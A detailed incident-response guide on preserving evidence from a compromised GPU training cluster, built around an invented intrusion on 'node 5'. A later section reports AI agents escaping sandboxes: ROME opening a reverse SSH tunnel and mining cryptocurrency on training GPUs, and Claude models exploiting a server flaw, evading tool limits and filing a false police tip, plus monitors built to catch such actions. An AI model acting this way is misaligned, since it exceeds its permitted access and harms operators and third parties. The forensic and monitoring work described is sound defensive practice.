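Unless another cleanup rule removes them first, Kubernetes keeps the records of finished pods until their number exceeds a set limit. Tenable's *Ensure that the --terminated-pod-gc-threshold argument is set as appropriate* gives the default limit as 12,500 pods. Huawei Cloud's *The Maximum Number of Terminated Pods That Can Be Kept* gives a limit of 1,000 for that company's managed service. A cluster that finishes 5,000 pods a day would keep each record for two and a half days under the first limit and less than five hours under the second.

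Files on the node disappear faster. According to Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection*, the kubelet looks for unused containers to remove every minute and unused images every five minutes. It starts deleting unused images when the disk is 85% full, stops at 80%, and spares only those less than two minutes old, according to the documentation for OKD, an open-source distribution of Kubernetes. A responder who saves a large memory copy to the node's own disk could push it past 85% and cause the kubelet to delete the image the intruder used.

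Container logs are small too. The monitoring company groundcover says they are usually limited to five files of 10 MB each, so a training job that prints 1 MB a minute would overwrite its first messages in less than an hour.

Responders can't recreate an image from its digest, so they should download the image by its digest on a clean machine and save it as an archive. If somebody has already deleted it from the registry, the copy in the node's cache may be the last one.

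Investigators can use a hash to tell whether someone changed a model checkpoint only by comparing it with one that the training job recorded when it saved the file, in a place the intruder couldn't edit. They also need to plan for the time hashing takes, which is more than eight minutes for 1 TB of weights at 2 GB/s.

### How a container checkpoint works

A container checkpoint saves a running container's memory and state for later analysis. Kubernetes' *Kubelet Checkpoint API* lists the feature as in beta since version 1.30 and on by default. It works like this:

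1. An administrator sends a request to the kubelet on the node, with the names of the namespace, pod and container.
2. The kubelet passes the request to the container runtime, which uses CRIU, an open-source tool for saving Linux processes, to pause the container and copy its memory.
3. The runtime writes an archive to /var/lib/kubelet/checkpoints on the node, and the container resumes.

The archive contains every memory page of every process in the container, along with the process tree, open files, network connections and any files that differ from the image. Investigators can examine these with the CRIU project's checkpointctl tool without restarting the container.

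Memory is worth preserving because it can reveal what an attacker was doing. In one of Goldoni and Stoyanov's tests, the saved memory of a web application contained a database query that checked whether the first character of the administrator's password was a 7. The attacker was guessing the password one character at a time. A network log would have shown only ordinary web requests.

Kubernetes designed container checkpointing for forensics. The design document, *KEP-2008*, explains that the original container keeps running and receives no notification that it was copied. However, checkpointing pauses the container during copying, so an intruder with an open shell may notice that the shell has stopped responding.

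The archive is uncompressed by default, so it needs as much disk space as the container's memory and changed files combined. The request times out after two minutes unless the administrator sets a longer limit. An operator can mount a separate disk at the checkpoint folder in advance so the archive doesn't overwrite deleted files on the main disk or trigger image cleanup.

In version 1.37, released in August, Kubernetes (2026) added an early version of pod-level checkpoints, which copy all of a pod's containers together. This version is of little use on a GPU node, because Kubernetes' *KEP-5823* (2026) excludes GPUs and other attached devices. *KEP-5823* also notes that Kubernetes may kill a pod that stops answering health checks while it is frozen. The new feature suspends those checks, but the danger also applies to the older single-container checkpoints. Before using one on a large container,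 a responder should find out whether a failed health check would restart it.

### Why GPU memory is hard to save

A program's GPU memory has no copy on disk. When the process ends, the driver releases the memory for other programs and discards its record of what was stored where. Ordinary memory-capture tools don't copy GPU memory, since they read only the RAM that Linux manages.

Machines that combine NVIDIA's Grace processor with a GPU are a partial exception. NVIDIA's *Coherent Driver-based Memory Management (CDMM)* describes one mode that exposes GPU memory to Linux as part of system memory, and another that does not expose it at all. Operators of these machines should test what their capture tool saves.

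On other machines, the main option is to have the driver move the data into host memory, where CRIU can save it. KEP-2008 still describes this as possible only for AMD's GPUs, but CRIU has also supported NVIDIA's since version 4.0. Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues (2025), in *CRIUgpu*, describe how it works:

1. The driver blocks new GPU work and waits for current work to finish. If this takes more than ten seconds, CRIU gives up and tries to return everything to normal.
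2. CRIU freezes the program's threads on the CPU.
3. The driver copies the GPU's memory into the process's host memory and releases the GPU.
4. CRIU saves the host memory, which now includes the GPU's data.

Saving a process takes longer the more data it holds. Stoyanov and colleagues took 77 seconds to save a training process that used 54 GB on one H100. Saving a smaller model took 13 seconds on one A100 and 55 seconds on four, because each GPU held its own copy. At the H100's rate, saving the 480 GB in use on node 5 would take more than 11 minutes, while Kubernetes' default limit is two minutes.

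Several things can make it fail:

- **Work across several GPUs.** When Stoyanov and colleagues published, NVIDIA's tool did not support NCCL, the library that most large jobs use to exchange data between GPUs. NVIDIA also listed memory shared between processes among the early limits.
- **Fast network adapters.** KEP-2008 warns that containers using InfiniBand, a common network for training clusters, can fail to checkpoint.
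- **Too little host memory.** The moved data counts towards the container's memory limit. If it exceeds the limit, Linux may kill the process and destroy the data the responder wanted.
- **Differences between GPU models.** A post on NVIDIA's forum, *Running cuda-checkpoint on SGLang fails on H200, but succeeds on H100*, reports just this problem with an inference server.

NVIDIA's tool can also run without CRIU, but this is risky on a suspicious inference server because the program's CPU threads keep running. Stoyanov and colleagues give the example of Ollama, which restarts GPU tasks that stop responding. A restart during the copy could destroy the evidence.

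A newer option in NVIDIA's *CUDA Checkpointing* lets another program copy the GPU's memory directly to storage, which avoids filling host memory. An organisation would need to write and test that program before an incident. Restoring a saved process requires a GPU of the same chip type, but investigators can search the saved data without restoring it.

Investigators may find less in an inference server's GPU memory than they hope, because it consists mostly of model weights and numerical working data, which is hard to turn back into text. The server normally receives prompts and prepares answers in host memory, where they may still be readable. GPU memory is more valuable if the intruder has deleted the model's files, or is training a model and hasn't saved it yet.

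### What live collection changes

Collecting evidence from a running machine changes it. Logging in creates a login record. Starting a tool may overwrite data that an exited program left in memory. Reading files can update their access times, so Brezinski and Killalea warn against running a program such as tar over the whole system. AWS's *Incident response and forensics* (2026) suggests copying memory with LiME, which loads a kernel module, and the host's sensors may report this as an attack. CRIU briefly inserts its own code into the processes it copies.

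Saving GPU memory changes the state of the running system the most. In *Reverse-engineering NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint for faster cold starts*, Finn watched the driver move a small test program's data. The program closed all 24 of its connections to the driver and disappeared from nvidia-smi, so a responder who listed GPU processes afterward would conclude that nothing was using the GPU.

Finn also found that clearing host memory to make room for the data took most of the time. On node 5, this would wipe up to 480 GB of free memory, which may contain traces of the intruder's earlier shells, so it is better to copy host memory first if the process seems likely to keep running until the copy finishes.

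The evidence is still useful after these changes if the responder's notes show who did what and when. The notes should also give the difference between the node's clock and UTC, because a two-minute error can make an effect appear to come before its cause.

A rootkit is a more serious problem. Brezinski and Killalea recommend running tools from read-only media, built so that they need no libraries from the suspicious machine. This avoids replaced programs and libraries, but even a trusted tool gets its list of processes from the kernel, and a rootkit like SANSAR's can hide some of them. A process list from node 5 is therefore stronger evidence that the listed processes were running than that no others were.

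A full copy of memory is harder to falsify. Analysis software can search it for the kernel's process records and compare them with the live list. A process that appears only in the memory copy was probably hidden. However, the capture tool also depends on the compromised kernel, so a sophisticated rootkit could alter what the tool reads. If the node is a virtual machine on the organisation's own servers, an administrator can avoid this by copying its memory from the host.

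An intruder could also interfere with the copying of GPU memory. Finn found that a thread inside the target process does the copying, using the NVIDIA library loaded there. An intruder who controls the process could have replaced that library with one that returns false data or ends the program.

### The first half-hour on node 5

Suppose that the auditor raises the alarm at 02:10 UTC and that two people respond. Node 5 has 2 TB of host memory, and an evidence server can receive data from it at 2 GB/s. One person works on the node and the other works elsewhere. The sizes are again invented:

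| Time | On node 5 | Data and copying time | From another machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Start a transcript, record the clock difference and prepare trusted tools | Almost none | Protect the node from deletion and suspend cleanup rules |
| 02:12 | Save processes, parents, connections, open files and GPU processes | Under 100 MB, a few seconds | Export events and Ray's job list |
| 02:13 | Copy the host memory of the process called python3, and its program file | 40 GB, 20 seconds | Export job definitions, pod specifications and image digests |
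| 02:14 | Copy all host memory | 2 TB, about 17 minutes | Export audit logs, cloud logs, registry logs and GPU telemetry; take an etcd snapshot |
| 02:31 | Copy the container's changed files and local logs | 430 GB, about 4 minutes | Save Ray's code packages and the container image |
| 02:35 | Start disk snapshots and decide whether to save GPU memory | Continues past 02:40 | Check that every file arrived, and complete the custody records |

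Copying 2,000 GB of memory at 2 GB/s takes about 17 minutes. The slowest part of the route limits the speed. A 10-gigabit network connection carries at most 1.25 GB/s, so the same copy would take about 27 minutes. At 1 gigabit, it would take almost four and a half hours.

Copying the python3 process separately at 02:13 duplicates 40 GB of the full copy, but it is worth the 20 seconds because the intruder could end the program at any time during the next 17 minutes. The smaller copy is also more consistent because the tool can pause a single process while copying it. Host memory keeps changing as the tool reads it, so the beginning and end of the full copy come from different moments.

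Most of the 430 GB at 02:31 is the model that the intruder downloaded. The GPUs are using 480 GB, and much of that is probably the same model loaded from those files. With the files and host memory already saved, the responders can reasonably leave GPU memory until last and accept that the attempt to capture it may fail.

The disks can't be copied in half an hour either, since 8 TB of local drives at 2 GB/s would take 67 minutes. A cloud provider can take snapshots of network volumes in the background, but these snapshots normally leave out the fast local drives on GPU machines, which the provider erases when the machine stops.

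Deletion protection comes first because the intruder or the cluster's own software could remove the node. AWS advises turning on protection against both and labelling the node so that colleagues leave it alone. AWS can't provide termination protection for spot instances, the discounted machines it may reclaim at short notice. If node 5 is a spot instance, the responders should assume they have less time.

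### If the node has to go in five minutes

If a manager decides that node 5 is too dangerous to leave connected, for instance because the intruder is copying data from it, the responders should first ask what will happen to the machine. Disconnecting the network leaves memory intact, so the responders can continue copying it to an attached disk. Turning off the power destroys memory but normally leaves the disks intact. Deleting a rented machine may destroy everything on it.

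In the worst case, they might divide the five minutes like this:

1. **First minute:** save the processes, command lines, connections and open files.
2. **Second minute:** copy the host memory and program file of python3, which takes about 20 seconds once the tool is running.
3. **Third and fourth minutes:** copy small changed files, logs, SSH keys and scheduled tasks, and leave out the 400 GB model. Its file names and sizes should be enough to identify it.
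4. **Fifth minute:** check that the copies have arrived and can be opened.

They would lose most of host memory, GPU memory and any deleted files on the local drives. A partial copy of host memory would be a poor use of the time, because they could copy only 600 GB of the 2 TB in five minutes at full speed, and analysis software may be unable to interpret that portion without the rest.

Disconnecting first is also risky because it can trigger what Brezinski and Killalea call "deadman switches", programs that destroy evidence when they lose their network connection. AWS's sample plan still isolates the machine before capturing memory, to stop further harm. On node 5, the quick copies at 02:12 and 02:13 take less than two minutes, so responders can usually make them before disconnecting anything.

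### Hashes, storage and custody

Anyone with enough access can edit a saved copy. Finn demonstrated this by changing a number in a program's saved GPU data from 103 to 424242, and the program then resumed counting from the new value. A responder should hash each item as soon as it exists and store the hashes separately from the evidence.

Brezinski and Killalea list sha1sum among their tools, but researchers have since shown how to make two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so SHA-256 is a better choice. The evidence server can calculate the hashes as the data arrives, so it doesn't have to read the 2 TB again. Splitting a large copy into pieces and hashing several at once helps, because one processor core may not keep up with 2 GB/s.

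A matching hash can show that a copy of a disk is identical to the original, but it can't do this for live memory, which changes while it is being copied. For a memory copy, the hash shows only that nobody has altered the copy since it was completed. Investigators have to judge the copy's accuracy from the tool used and the responder's notes.

Write-once storage blocks changes and deletions until a set date. It should be in a separate cloud account from the cluster, since the intruder may have administrator rights in the cluster's account. Analysts should work on a second copy of the evidence and leave the stored one alone.

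The chain of custody is the record of who collected, held and examined each item. In a cluster it also has to show which container the item came from, because pod names repeat. Goldoni and Stoyanov recommend tying each checkpoint to its image digest, container ID, pod ID and namespace. A record for node 5's memory might look like this:

| Detail | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Host memory of node 5, 2 TB in 200 pieces |
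| Collection | First responder, 02:14:10 to 02:30:50 UTC |
| Clock | Node 1.8 seconds ahead of UTC |
| Source | Machine ID, with the IDs and image digests of all running containers |
| Tool | Name, version and hash; loaded a kernel module at 02:14:02 |
| Integrity | SHA-256 hash of each piece, in a list the responder signed |
| Storage | Encrypted, in a write-once bucket in a separate account |
| Later access | 09:30 UTC: analyst made a working copy, and all hashes matched |

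Brezinski and Killalea add that evidence for a court must be complete. Responders should therefore also save the records that cleared job B and the researcher's notebook, because a lawyer may ask why the investigation ruled out the job and the notebook.

### Prompts and other people's data

A copy of memory is highly sensitive. The Kubelet Checkpoint API page warns that it can include private data and encryption keys, which anyone who owns the archive can read. KEP-5823 recommends protecting checkpoints like stored passwords. On an inference server, the copy may also contain customers' prompts. On node 5, the intruder's prompts could include documents stolen from someone else.

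Brezinski and Killalea advise against collecting private data without strong justification, and against showing it to people who would not normally have access. This can conflict with the need to copy all host memory, because a shared node may be running jobs for people unconnected to the incident. Copying only the suspicious container may be enough if there is no sign of a rootkit or administrator access. Otherwise, the responders need the full copy, but they can encrypt it, limit who may open it and record each search.

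Nobody can delete personal data from write-once storage before the lock expires. An organisation can therefore start with a short lock, such as 90 days, and extend it if the investigation continues. Most services let users extend a lock but not shorten it.

A checkpoint also contains the intruder's running program. According to Kubernetes, a restored container continues from exactly where it stopped, so the program might try to contact the intruder again. Investigators should restore the checkpoint only on an isolated machine.

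### Retention before an incident

Investigators can collect only the logs that were kept. Trend Micro's guidance on Kubernetes audit logs recommends keeping them for at least 30 days, which is short for this kind of intrusion. ShadowRay's intruders held some machines for months, so a 30-day log would have lost the record of their arrival long before anyone looked.

Small records can be kept longer. An audit log that grows by 5 GB a day takes up about 1.8 TB in a year, less than one copy of node 5's memory. Job histories, image digests and checkpoint hashes are usually much smaller. It makes sense to keep all of these for at least a year, and to forward Kubernetes events to the same store before they expire after an hour. Full prompts and answers are larger and more private, so many organisations will want to delete them within days or weeks.

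Some evidence is lost unless software collects it the moment an alert fires. Saving the process list and network connections automatically takes seconds and uses few resources. Automatic checkpoints are riskier because, as KEP-2008 warns, too many can fill a node's disk, and an intruder could set off alerts deliberately to make that happen. Operators should limit how many checkpoints the system takes and test checkpointing on every GPU model and driver version they use.

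Retention rules also keep deleting logs during an investigation. If the audit log keeps entries for 30 days and responders take two weeks to realise they need it, they will have lost the oldest two weeks of entries that existed when the alarm went off. Someone should have the authority to suspend deletion across every log store on the first night, and know in advance how to do it.

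## Reconstructing events and finding the cause

The responders have copied node 5's memory and logs, and they have exported records from the systems around it. These records use different clocks and different names for the same machine or process. To find out who sent job E to Ray and what happened next, investigators have to put the records in order and work out which ones describe the same event.

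### Building a timeline

Investigators usually convert every timestamp to UTC, which most cloud logs already use. Ray stores job times as milliseconds since the start of 1970, Linux kernel log times are in seconds since the machine started, and a firewall may print local time without naming the time zone. Where clocks go back in autumn, one hour of local time occurs twice. Keeping the original timestamp beside the converted one lets somebody else check the conversion.

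The same kind of timestamp can also mean different things. The time in a flow record may be the moment a connection opened or only the minute in which it carried data. If a GPU's memory use rises between two readings taken 30 seconds apart, the program could have started at any point in between. Investigators should record such events as a time range.

A clock may still be wrong after conversion. Checking it against a reliable clock gives its error today, but the error may have been different during the intrusion. A better method is to find ordinary events that two systems both recorded on the day of the intrusion, such as a node's regular connections to its log server, and take the median difference between their times. Events from before the break-in are safer to use, because an intruder with administrator rights can change a node's clock. The spread of the differences gives a margin of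 error. If two events are closer together than that margin, investigators can't tell from the timestamps which came first.

Investigators then join the records by the identifiers they share:

| Identifier | Records it connects | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Job ID | Job history, output files, scheduler records | Ray can give one job two IDs, one for the submission and one for the program that connects to the cluster |
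| Pod ID | Audit log, events, container checkpoints | A replacement pod may have the same name, so the name is not enough |
| Process ID with start time | Process starts, connections, GPU processes | Linux reuses process numbers, and a process can have a different number inside its container |
| GPU ID | GPU readings, job allocations | The short numbers 0 to 7 can change after a restart, unlike the GPU's long unique ID |
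| Network address and ports | Host events, firewall and flow records | Many pods can share an address, and a gateway may change it on the way out |

The timeline should also show gaps in the evidence. For each source, investigators note the period it covers and the kinds of event it records. Finding no trace of an event suggests it didn't happen only if the source was working at the time and would have recorded it. AWS flow logs, for example, don't record requests to the instance metadata service, so their absence from those logs isn't evidence that none were made.

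Before collecting more evidence, investigators should list the explanations that fit the timeline and the other evidence each would have left. High GPU usage doesn't help distinguish a dishonest employee from an outside intruder, because both would cause it. A record that would exist under only one explanation is far more useful, even if it takes longer to get.

### Who submitted job E?

The seven records below are invented, like the rest of the node 5 case. Node 5's clock was 1.8 seconds ahead of UTC. The firewall logs events in US Eastern time, five hours behind UTC, and its clock was 42 seconds ahead. The investigators measured the firewall's error to within one second by comparing 50 ordinary connections that both the firewall and node 5's sensor had recorded earlier in the day.

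| | Source | Time in the record | UTC | Event | How it joins the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firewall | 18:38:41 | 23:37:59 | An engineer's laptop connects to Ray's job port on node 5 | Node 5's address and port |
| 2 | Ray's job list | 23:38:02 | 23:38:00 | Job E starts | Submission ID and node ID |
| 3 | Host sensor | 23:38:02 | 23:38:00 | Ray's job runner starts a shell | Same command as in job E's record |
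| 4 | Host sensor | 23:38:05 | 23:38:03 | Python connects to an outside address | Its parent is the shell in record 3 |
| 5 | Firewall | 18:38:45 | 23:38:03 | Node 5 connects to an outside address | Same addresses and ports as record 4 |
| 6 | Host sensor | 23:38:14 | 23:38:12 | A download tool requests the node's cloud credentials | Its parent is the reverse shell that Python started |
| 7 | CloudTrail | 23:52:10 | 23:52:10 | Someone uses the node's role to list storage buckets from outside | Node 5's machine ID, in the session name |

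With both the time zone and the clock error corrected, the laptop's connection comes about a second before job E began. If the investigators had corrected only the time zone, the connection would have appeared about 40 seconds after the job began, and they might have dismissed it as a colleague looking at the dashboard.

The events are only one second apart, too close to order by timestamps alone. But flow records from inside the cluster show no other connection to Ray's job port in the preceding minute, and a job can't start before somebody submits it. The firewall also shows the same laptop connecting just before jobs C and D, which makes a coincidence unlikely.

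The session name in record 7 shows that the credentials came from node 5 but not which process fetched them, because the metadata service gives every program on the machine the same keys until it renews them. The cloud provider's logging agent also had those keys. The download tool is the more likely source, since it ran under a reverse shell and the keys were used from an unfamiliar address 14 minutes later.

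The timeline leads to a laptop, which is not the same as leading to its owner. The engineer says that he submitted nothing. He does use an AI coding agent, and the cluster runs a version of Ray with the browser flaw described earlier, so the investigators have three explanations to test:

| Explanation | What else should exist | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer submitted the job | A Ray command or script on the laptop | Nothing, but he could have deleted it, and the laptop doesn't log which program opens a connection |
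| A malicious web page submitted it through his browser | A domain name that resolved first to an outside address and then to node 5's | No lookups, because the office DNS server deletes them after 24 hours |
| His coding agent submitted it | A Ray command in the agent's tool-call log | No such command, in a log that a company server kept for the whole evening |

The tool-call log is complete and the engineer couldn't edit it, so the investigators can rule out the agent. Because the DNS log is missing, they can't rule out either of the other two explanations. The browser's history isn't enough to decide between them, because it lists the pages he opened but not the advertisements on those pages, and an advertisement could have carried the attack.

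Job C slightly favours the web page. It tested whether Ray would run a command, something an engineer who uses the cluster every day would already know. However, a careful insider could have added the test to look like an outsider. The outside address that used the credentials doesn't help tell an insider from an outsider, because anyone can rent a server.

The investigators should therefore write that job E came through a connection from this laptop, and that they can't tell whether the engineer or a web page made that connection. A manager would probably read "The engineer's laptop attacked the cluster" as an accusation, even though it would be true in a sense. If the DNS server had kept its lookups for a week, one search of them might have cleared him.

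### ROME

A similar comparison of logs at Alibaba implicated an AI agent rather than clearing it. *Let It Flow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how an Alibaba-affiliated team built ROME, an open-source model that writes software by running commands and reading the results. The team trained ROME partly by reinforcement learning, which scores each attempt at a task, called an episode, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The commands run in a sandbox, an environment meant to limit what they can reach.

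Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to reach internal systems, and others were for traffic that resembled cryptomining. The team first suspected a mistake in its rules for outgoing traffic or a break-in from outside, which was sensible because one of these would cause such alerts on most clusters.

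The violations then recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team compared the firewall alert times with system telemetry and training traces, which record what the agent did in each episode. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent used tools and ran code. The model's logs contained the tool calls and code that had led to the traffic.

In the instance the paper calls most striking, the agent opened and used a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. It also mined cryptocurrency on GPUs that the team had set aside for training, though neither activity was part of its tasks.

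The match in time is weak evidence. *Let It Flow* reports that the team's sandbox system can run tens of thousands of sandboxes at once. At that scale, almost any alert will coincide with an episode in which an agent is running code. The tool calls are much better evidence because they connect the model's output to the network activity. If an outside intruder had taken over a training server, the firewall would have recorded traffic with no matching tool call.

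The account of the incident takes up only two paragraphs and leaves out a good deal that another investigator would want to know:

- **The commands.** Without them, readers can't tell whether ROME wrote the mining command itself or ran somebody else's code that contained a miner. This is a real possibility. The team later planted malicious files in code repositories on purpose, to train its agents to resist them.
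- **The account that received the money.** A miner normally needs a wallet address or a pool account. If the address belonged to an employee or a known criminal group, that would suggest a person was behind the mining.
- **The way out of the sandbox.** The sandbox system can restrict each sandbox's network access, but the account doesn't say whether those restrictions were on, or how code in a sandbox reached the training GPUs.
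- **The scale.** The account gives no dates and no number of alerts, episodes or GPUs. It also doesn't say how long the mining lasted or whether it earned anything.

The team had logs that readers don't have, and it is probably right that the agent's tool calls started the activity. Its explanation of why the model made those calls has less support. The paper calls them "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, but its account describes no experiment that tests this.

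### What the press added

Several news reports attributed a motive to the agent. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) suggests that the agent decided more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. The paper describes no such reasoning by the agent and states that the tasks did not require the activity.

It is unclear whether rewards encouraged the agent to mine cryptocurrency. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* rejects the idea of a conscious decision but describes mining as a way to get a high score. Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining* also suggests that rewards encouraged the behaviour. However, the coding tasks used software tests for feedback, and it is hard to see how mining would help a program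 pass a test. The team could check by comparing the scores of episodes with mining to those of similar episodes without it, but its account of the incident reports no such comparison.

Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connects the case to "convergent instrumental goals", the theory that AI systems with very different aims would all find it useful to acquire things such as money and computing power. ROME's behaviour is consistent with this theory, but a model might also behave this way after seeing many mining scripts in its training data. The published evidence isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

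News coverage of the ROME case also has factual problems. SC Media dates the alerts to between 3 and 7 March, but Wang and colleagues had already posted their paper on 31 December 2025. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the researchers tightened the model's restrictions afterwards, but the paper describes new safety training data and tests, not tighter restrictions on the sandbox. An investigator who built a timeline from news reports would get the month wrong and might assume that the team had closed the route out of the sandbox.

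### Finding an agent's actions months later

ROME's developers began with a network alert. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched through transcripts of what its models had done. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
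- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a token or fee that protected data
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a web-fetching tool

Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the company gave no count of incidents or of transcripts reviewed, so outsiders can't work out how often such actions happen. Most of the cases came from a review that began in July with cybersecurity tests, later expanded to other tests with internet access, and was still unfinished in October.

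On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website while inventing and performing example tasks on random web pages. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The submission would have looked like an ordinary website visit in a firewall log, so an alert like ROME's would probably not have caught it.

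A transcript search can also miss an intrusion if it leaves out relevant transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan left out some tests that had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator, and found a break-in from January that it had missed.

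The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, about 2% of the total, and found no other incidents as serious. The wider search is reassuring, but the original mistake was about which tests had been online, and network logs for each test would have shown that directly.

Anthropic also describes a faster approach in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A classifier checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call before execution, ends the task and alerts a person. This leaves a record with an exact time, which makes the incident far easier to investigate than one found in a transcript three months later.

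### Telling an intruder from an agent

A host sensor may record almost the same events whether an AI agent runs a command or an intruder breaks into the software that runs the agent. In both cases, the agent's software starts a shell, which downloads a file and opens a connection. The record of which process started which (process lineage) is therefore less useful for telling the two apart, and investigators have to find out where the instruction came from.

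| Cause | What the records should show | What could produce the same records |
|---|---|---|
| Outside intruder | Commands with no matching tool call or approved job, often soon after a connection to an exposed service | An agent with an incomplete tool-call log |
| Insider | An employee's login, then a job or prompt that asks for the activity | An intruder using that employee's credentials |
| Faulty job | Approved code that makes the same connection each time it runs | An intruder who altered a package that the code downloads |
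| AI agent | A tool call containing the command, in the same sandbox, with no instruction to run it | Hidden instructions in a web page or file that the agent read |

**Tool-call traces** are the most important records for separating these causes. A useful trace contains the exact command, its start and end times, its result, and everything the model had read up to that point. Without the earlier text, an investigator can't tell whether the model produced the command unprompted or copied an instruction from a web page. The operator should keep the trace outside the sandbox, where the agent's commands can't change it. In ROME's system, requests from a sandbox to the model already all go through a proxy, which would be a good place to save the trace.

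A trace may show that the agent ran a script but not what the script did. The investigator then needs the host sensor's record of the processes the script started, matched to the tool call by sandbox and time.

Investigators need a **sandbox identity** to link process, network and cloud records. Each sandbox needs its own ID, which should appear in all three, and preferably its own credentials. If 60 sandboxes share a node's address, a firewall alert that identifies only the node could refer to any of them. Shared credentials cause the same problem in a cloud audit log.

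**Per-episode network logs** link traffic to a single attempt at a task. They should record when each connection opened as well as when it carried data. Otherwise, if an agent opens a tunnel and the system reuses the sandbox while the tunnel is still open, the tunnel's later traffic will seem to belong to the next episode. A proxy meant to handle all outgoing traffic can add the episode's ID to each record, but firewall logs are still needed to catch traffic that bypasses the proxy.

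These records don't have to take up much space. At an assumed 200 KB per episode, tool-call traces for a million episodes would fill 200 GB, a tenth the size of the copy of node 5's memory. Operators should still protect the records like other evidence.

Investigators can also rerun the job in an isolated copy of the sandbox. If approved code tries to make the same connection each time, the code is probably the cause. An AI agent is harder to test this way because the same prompt can lead to different commands. If an agent opens a tunnel in one episode out of a thousand, the chance of seeing no tunnel in 100 repeats is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90%. A hundred repeats without a tunnel would therefore be only weak evidence that the agent was not the cause.

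An incident can also have more than one cause. An intruder started the model on node 5, but the model may itself be working as an agent, with other programs carrying out the tool calls it outputs. The copy of host memory may show this if it still holds those tool calls. If investigators find one that lists storage buckets, they should compare its time with the calls in CloudTrail, because the model, rather than the intruder, may have issued some of the commands that followed the break-in.

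## Isolating the cluster and returning it to service

By 02:40, the responders have copied node 5's host memory, files and logs, but the intruder's model is still running there. They have to cut off the intruder without destroying evidence they haven't copied or stopping more of their colleagues' work than necessary.

### Ways to isolate a node

| Action | What it stops | What it destroys | What the intruder notices |
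|---|---|---|---|
| Block outbound traffic | Remote control, data theft and contact with mining pools | Little, unless a program erases evidence when it loses its connection | A dead connection, within seconds |
| Close job submission | New jobs, including everyone else's | Nothing | An error at the next attempt |
| Stop new scheduling on the node | New pods or Slurm jobs there | Nothing | Usually nothing |
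| Pause a container | Its processes on the CPU | Connections that time out | A frozen session |
| Evict work | The evicted pods' activity on that node | Those pods' memory and temporary files | A lost session, perhaps followed by a fresh copy elsewhere |
| Shut down the node | Everything on it | All memory and, on many rented GPU machines, the local drives | A lost connection that could pass for a crash |

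Blocking outbound traffic is usually the best first step, because it prevents most further harm and leaves the programs in memory. The block needs exceptions for the evidence server and the log store, and it also has to cover connections that are already open. The firewall rules in Google Cloud's *Mitigate security incidents* stop new outbound TCP connections but not UDP traffic, which some tunnels use. Google lists a separate step, removing the machine's external address, that breaks existing connections to the outside.

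Kubernetes network policies probably won't isolate node 5, because its Ray pod uses the node's own network, where such policies generally have no effect. The responders need to use the cloud provider's firewall instead. If the node is connected to a separate RDMA network, they have to disconnect it from that too.

The first network block may also have gaps. According to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026), the hosting company Northflank changed its network rules 19 minutes after an alert in October, then changed them twice more in the next 63 minutes. Responders should test the block from the node itself.

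Google Cloud warns that intruders who realise they have been discovered may delete data or destroy workloads. If that risk is too high, it suggests that responders consider deleting the workload before investigating further. This makes sense for a service that could wipe a customer database, but on node 5 the responders would have lost the contents of memory.

"Drain" means different things in Slurm and Kubernetes, and confusing the two can cause a serious mistake. Draining a Slurm node stops new jobs from starting there and lets the current ones finish, while draining a Kubernetes node evicts its pods. The Kubernetes command "cordon" only stops new pods from being scheduled on the node, so it doesn't affect jobs sent straight to Ray, whose pod is already running there.

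Pausing a container preserves its memory, but Kubernetes may restart the container if it fails a health check. If the container is part of a multi-node training job, the other nodes will wait for it until they time out, which in PyTorch happens after about ten minutes by default.

On node 5, the responders block outbound traffic, close Ray's job port and cordon the node. They let the program run until they have either saved the GPU memory or given up trying.

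### Why deleted work comes back

Suspending a malicious Kubernetes Job deletes its running pods, just as deleting the Job does. The cloud's autoscaler may then remove any node left empty, along with its local disks.

Deleting a malicious workload may not stop the intruder, because Kubernetes controllers compare what is running with the stored definitions and start whatever is missing. If a Deployment's definition contains a malicious image, deleting its pod makes the controller start another copy, perhaps on a clean node. Slurm similarly requeues batch jobs by default after a node fails. Many organisations also use a tool that applies definitions from a code repository. If the intruder changed the repository, the tool may restore the malicious version minutes after someone deletes it.

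Responders can prevent this by saving the definition and then adding an admission rule that rejects the image's digest. The controller will keep requesting replacements, but the API server will reject them. Responders can then stop the original when they are ready.

The same problem affects whole machines. An isolated machine often stops responding to health checks, and Google's node auto-repair can then re-create it. Google Cloud therefore advises removing the machine from its managed group before restricting its network access. The operator can then add a clean machine to the group.

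The intruder's program on node 5 is not in the Ray pod's definition, so a replacement pod would start without it. But the replacement would accept jobs on the same port, so the intruder could submit job E again.

### Whether to stop a training run

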